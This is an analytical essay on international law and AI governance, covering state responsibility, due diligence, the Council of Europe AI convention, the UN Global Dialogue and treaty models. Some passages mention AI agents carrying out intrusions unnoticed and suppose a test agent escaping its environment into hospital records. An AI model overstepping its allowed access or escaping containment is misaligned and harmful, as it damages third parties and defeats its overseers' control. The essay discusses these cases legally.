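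International law also excuses some otherwise unlawful acts, but the excuses fit this case badly. A state may take proportionate countermeasures to make another state stop a wrongful act, but only if that state is responsible for the original attack. If criminals had used the neighbour's servers, the ministry would have no such right, unless perhaps the neighbour had failed in its own duty to stop them. The UN's International Law Commission says that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if it has misjudged the situation. The ministry would also find it awkward to claim that it was pressing its neighbour to obey the law when the ministry didn't know it was doing anything.

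Necessity can excuse harm to an innocent state, but only if the act was the sole way to avert a grave and imminent peril and did not seriously impair that state's essential interests. Those interests plausibly include a working hospital.

### Would due diligence cover it?

In this context, the duty of due diligence mainly concerns what other people do from a state's territory. It does not replace the obligation governing the state's own operations, even though a ministry that had tested its system carefully might prefer to be judged by due diligence, which requires only reasonable steps.

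It matters more for incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where a private company's agents cause the harm. Poland and Sweden say that a state must not "knowingly" allow the use of its territory for acts that violate other states' rights, and Canada expects a state to respond "once aware". An AI agent may finish such an act before any official knows about it. After the events of 2026, governments can hardly claim not to know that agents sometimes act this way, but knowing about a general risk is different from knowing about a particular intrusion.

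A duty to monitor for harm would narrow the gap. In *The Obligation Within the Obligation* (2026), a post on Völkerrechtsblog, Enenu Okwori treats monitoring as part of due diligence. For AI, this might mean requiring developers to log what their agents do and report break-ins quickly. A victim would still have no claim against a government that had done all this but failed to prevent the harm. As with autonomous strikes in war, only a rule that makes the state liable regardless of fault would cover that case.

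### Autonomous ships and foreign servers

Cedric Pfeiler's post *Access to the Logbook* (2026) is about how the flag state of an autonomous ship (the state where it is registered) has too little access to the records it needs from servers abroad. The International Maritime Organization's code for such ships took effect on 1 July 2026. People in remote operations centres oversee or steer the ships using video, radar and position data.

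Pfeiler uses an advisory opinion and the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills* judgment to work out what due diligence requires of the flag state under Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under the opinion, the state must "do its utmost", and the judgment requires vigilance in enforcing rules and monitoring operators. He divides the duty into making rules, overseeing compliance and enforcing the rules. Oversight and enforcement depend on the ship's data, including its location and maintenance records.

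Flag states used to control their ships largely through the master. Opinio Juris' *Is the Captain a Code* (2026) describes the master as a "personal jurisdictional pivot" between ship and flag state. The IMO's new code for autonomous ships keeps a human master but lets the master work from a remote centre, as Neves da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*. Both the master and the records may therefore be in another state's territory.

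The obligation to respect other states' sovereignty limits how a flag state can obtain records held on a foreign server. If its investigators copied them without permission, they would be exercising police powers in another state. The Netherlands notes that states have traditionally regarded such investigations as a violation of sovereignty unless the other state has agreed to them, although opinions now differ on what counts as a violation. The African Union rejects enforcement on foreign territory even when it does no harm. This supports Pfeiler's conclusion that flag states need agreements with the states where the servers are, since an investigation carried out with consent does not violate sovereignty.

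He may be too quick to rule out anything less. A duty to do one's utmost does not require success, so a flag state that sought an agreement and was refused has not obviously breached Article 94. The state could also refuse to register any ship whose operator cannot keep a full copy of the records within the state's reach. That would be quicker than negotiating with every country that hosts a server, though the state might lose some shipowners to less demanding flag states.

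## Treaties, UN dialogue and how international lawyers frame AI governance

Sari, van Benthem and Pfeiler start from a legal rule and ask how it applies to a machine. *AI and International Law's Algorithmic Geographies*, another EJIL:Talk! post from 2026, observes that this has been the usual approach for most of the past decade. International lawyers have treated AI, when they have considered it at all, as an object of regulation, asking which existing rules apply to it and whether states need new treaties. Governments have meanwhile been trying answers to the treaty question, including a convention drafted at the Council of Europe, a new organisation promoted by China and an annual UN forum.

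### AI as more than an object of regulation

The post's title suggests that the subject can also be approached through geography. Critical legal scholars have been interested for some time in how lawyers picture the world before they apply rules to it. Opinio Juris' *A World in Upheaval, International Law Out of Frame* (2025), for example, argues that part of the discipline's current difficulty comes from lawyers' reliance on inherited concepts, maps and models, which may cause them to miss whatever those leave out.

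Border control illustrates the difference. Suppose a government uses software to score travellers by risk. A lawyer who treats the software as an object of regulation will ask whether it discriminates on a prohibited ground, such as race, and whether an officer checks the results. A critical scholar will also ask how the software has changed the border. If it flags a woman when she books a ticket at home, she has in effect undergone a border check there. The software may have flagged her because she resembles other travellers in some way that no discrimination law mentions.

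The journal has also published a review by Mignot-Mahdavi (2024), *Anti-Solutionism and Anti-Formalism in Global Algorithmic Governance Studies*, of a book by Claudia Aradau and Tobias Blanke on government by algorithm. "Solutionism" is the belief that a social problem is a technical one that can be fixed. She writes that digital ways of governing now exist alongside older ones, and that the mixture brings new actors, new sites of governance and new ways of making law. EJIL: The Podcast!'s *Owning the Future?* (2025) presents international law and technology as a "critical project", with examples ranging from border control to the targeting tools that Israel has used in Gaza.

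Some of these scholars are pessimistic about what law can do. In *The Critical Subject and the Subject of Critique in International Law* (2023), Gordon, Mignot-Mahdavi and Van Den Meerssche find the usual liberal regulatory responses inadequate. Geoff Gordon has since compared the practices of international lawyers with the design of neural networks. According to the Asser Institute's *[New publication] What international law and artificial intelligence have in common* (2026), he concludes that using law to reshape a society's underlying assumptions may only entangle the two further.

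This work is good at identifying what a rule fails to cover, but it is less useful to a diplomat who has to vote on a paragraph within days. Still, the two approaches are easier to combine than the critics sometimes imply. The critical questions of who gets to write a rule and which activities its drafters left out matter a good deal for the existing proposals.

### The first Global Dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns analysed it on EJIL:Talk! on 16 October, in *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). They call it the first universal forum with a General Assembly mandate where governments and others can deliberate on AI governance. The Assembly created it by consensus in Resolution 79/325. The Dialogue was not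 designed to adopt binding rules, and the Geneva meeting adopted none. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

Most earlier initiatives came from regional bodies or small groups of countries, such as the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Ayalew and his co-authors see the Dialogue as a place where states can compare and contest different regulatory approaches and, where appropriate, make them work together. They do not expect it to replace the earlier initiatives.

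But "dialogues are not concurrent monologues", they write, and participants need some shared understanding of the problem. They looked for one in the participants' statements and concluded that a global approach based on human rights divides jurisdictions. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did those of Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes cooperation on building AI capacity. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, by contrast, referred explicitly to human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law.

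The statements show a difference in emphasis, but they are weaker evidence of disagreement. Japan signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is largely about human rights, in February 2025. Türkiye is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Uruguay, which included human rights in its own statement, also belongs to the Group of 77, whose joint statement omitted them. A bloc of more than 130 countries tends to say only what all its members can accept. The omission may mean that some members object to the language, or just that the group had other priorities for a short speech.

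Participants also lacked a common understanding of the basic principles of governance. Many wanted some coordination of regulation, but Ayalew and colleagues found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. This is partly because Resolution 79/325 limits the Dialogue to non-military AI.

### Would access to AI produce commitments?

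One theme that did recur was universal access to AI technology, together with governments' ability to set the conditions for that access. The authors think this theme could produce some commitments. It also suits the UN, which counts development among its main purposes.

They are probably right that access is the easiest theme to agree on in principle, because developing countries want the technology and the countries that export it want customers. But "access" can mean very different things. It might mean that a ministry in Malawi can afford a subscription to a foreign chatbot, or that Malawian engineers can run a model on computers they control and adapt it to Chichewa. A state that only has the subscription can lose it if the supplier raises the price or the supplier's government restricts exports.

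TWAILR's *TWAILing AI Governance* draws on Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of scholars who argue that international law sustains global hierarchies. It describes AI rules as reflecting the priorities of the Global North and warns that poorer countries could become more technologically dependent. An access programme that only offered discounted subscriptions would do little to prevent this. The second element of Ayalew and colleagues' proposal, the ability to govern access, is therefore more valuable than the first, but suppliers have less reason to support it.

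States have tried to write technology transfer into a treaty before. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required companies mining the deep seabed to make their technology available, on fair commercial terms, to an international mining enterprise and in some cases to developing countries. The United States and several other industrial states stayed out partly because of this requirement, and a further agreement in 1994 replaced it with a general duty to cooperate. For AI, commitments to train officials or fund shared computing centres look much more likely than a commitment to hand over advanced models. Private companies own most of those models, so governments could not simply give them away.

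Access and human rights may also be closer than they appear in the statements. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, so a delegation could present access as a human right, which might appeal to both camps. However, the argument would carry the least legal weight against the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, because it has signed but never ratified the Covenant.

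### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Non-European countries helped draft it and may join. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. Signing alone doesn't make a state a party, and the convention required five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. None of the five recent EJIL:Talk! posts on AI is about the convention, so this account is based on the treaty text.

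The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, throughout their life cycle. How much it requires depends on who is using the system:

| Use of AI | What the convention requires |
|---|---|
| A tax office selects people for audit | The state must apply the convention in full |
| A contractor does this for the tax office | The same |
| A private employer screens job applicants | The state must address the risks, but may choose other measures |
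| An intelligence agency analyses phone records | The state need not apply the convention if the work protects national security |
| An army selects targets | Nothing, because national defence is outside the scope |
| A laboratory develops an unreleased model | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The main compromise concerned private companies. Each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to them or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Civil society groups campaigned against a lighter regime for companies during the negotiations, with reason, since companies develop and run most AI systems. A party that chooses the second option must still act in line with the convention's purpose, but a breach would be hard to prove.

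The exemption for research is narrower than it looks. If a company is testing an unreleased agent and the agent gets out of the test environment and into a hospital's patient records, the exemption would probably not apply, because testing of that sort plainly has the potential to interfere with the right to privacy.

For systems within its scope, the convention requires states to provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and to have a framework for assessing and reducing risks. States must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the convention bans nothing. Many of its provisions let each party choose how to comply. A government with decent data protection and anti-discrimination laws might have to change little.

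### A Chinese-backed organisation and a possible global convention

In July 2026 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang of China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. That concern, which Ayalew and his co-authors also identified at the UN, is therefore the organisation's natural subject. The recent AI posts on EJIL:Talk! do not examine this agreement either.

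A treaty can found an organisation without regulating anything. It typically provides for membership, voting, a secretariat and a budget, and members may have to pay dues without any obligation to make AI systems safer. The OECD also rests on a treaty, but its 2019 AI principles are a non-binding recommendation. The Shanghai agreement will matter most for AI policy if the organisation acquires money and computers to share, or if its technical standards spread among members that buy Chinese systems. Critics of Western rule-making may welcome an alternative, but using a Chinese model instead of an American one in its hospitals would not obviously make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers.

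Others want a general AI treaty open to the whole world. In 2024 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention on global AI challenges. Under this kind of treaty, states first agree on general aims and set up regular meetings, then add protocols with specific obligations as knowledge and political support grow. The model is the ozone regime, which began with the Vienna Convention of 1985. That convention contained hardly any specific obligations, but the Montreal Protocol followed two years later with a schedule for cutting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every UN member has since joined the protocol.

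One encouraging similarity is that a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals, just as a few now make the most advanced AI chips. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with states that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. An AI protocol could do the same with chips, but only if the states that control the supply were willing. However, the chemical companies could sell substitutes, while a government that thinks advanced AI will decide its military and economic position has no substitute for it. The UN climate convention of 1992 followed the same model, but emissions kept rising for decades.

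### Who is bound, what they owe and what follows a breach

| | Who is bound | What they owe | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that have ratified it, once it is in force | Whatever the text requires, which may be little | The state must stop and repair the harm; other parties may suspend the treaty if the breach is serious enough; a court can rule only if the states have accepted its jurisdiction |
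| Soft law | Nobody legally, though companies as well as states can sign up | Nothing legally; others expect them to follow what they endorsed | Criticism and loss of trust |
| Dialogue | Nobody | Nothing, beyond what they choose to promise there | There is no obligation to breach |

The case for a treaty is that it gives other states a right to complain. A government that breaks a treaty wrongs the other parties and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse, whereas breaking a promise in a declaration only embarrasses it. A treaty also tends to outlast the minister who signed it, since withdrawal usually takes formal notice and some months.

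The Council of Europe's AI convention provides little enforcement. Parties report periodically to a conference of the parties and must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. No court can rule on a complaint under the convention unless the states involved agree. Someone in a Council of Europe country who is harmed by a biased AI system would do better to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, under which individuals can take a state to court in Strasbourg. Fewer states would join a stricter AI treaty, and those that stayed out might well be the ones with the strongest AI industries.

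Soft law is quicker to write and revise than a treaty, and it can include the companies that build the systems. It can also turn into binding law. For example, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, with small changes. Sceptics reply that companies and governments keep voluntary promises only as long as it suits them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025, and several missed the deadline. Yet most of them did publish something, and no treaty on the subject could have entered into force in nine months. Soft law seems to work best for definitions, reporting and technical practice, where it is easy to follow.

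A dialogue can include states that would never sign a treaty with one another. It also lets countries left out of smaller groups say what they want, and *Dialogue as Governance* shows what outsiders can learn by comparing the answers. The danger is that states will talk instead of deciding. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and, twelve years later, still had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Governments that prefer no rules can attend such meetings indefinitely while giving up almost nothing. Unlike those talks, the Dialogue can be useful without every state accepting a single text. For example, if ten governments agree in New York in 2027 to fund a shared computing centre, no other state can veto it.

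These forms conflict less than the argument over them suggests, since the same rule can pass through all of them on its way to becoming law. Their gaps are a bigger problem. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence, the Global Dialogue excludes military AI, and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons deal only with weapons. A military system that sifts intercepted calls and recommends whom to watch, while a person makes the decisions, falls outside all three. General international law still applies to it, including IHL during armed conflict. The instruments written specifically for such systems are mostly soft law, such as the political declaration on responsible military use of AI that the United States launched in 2023.
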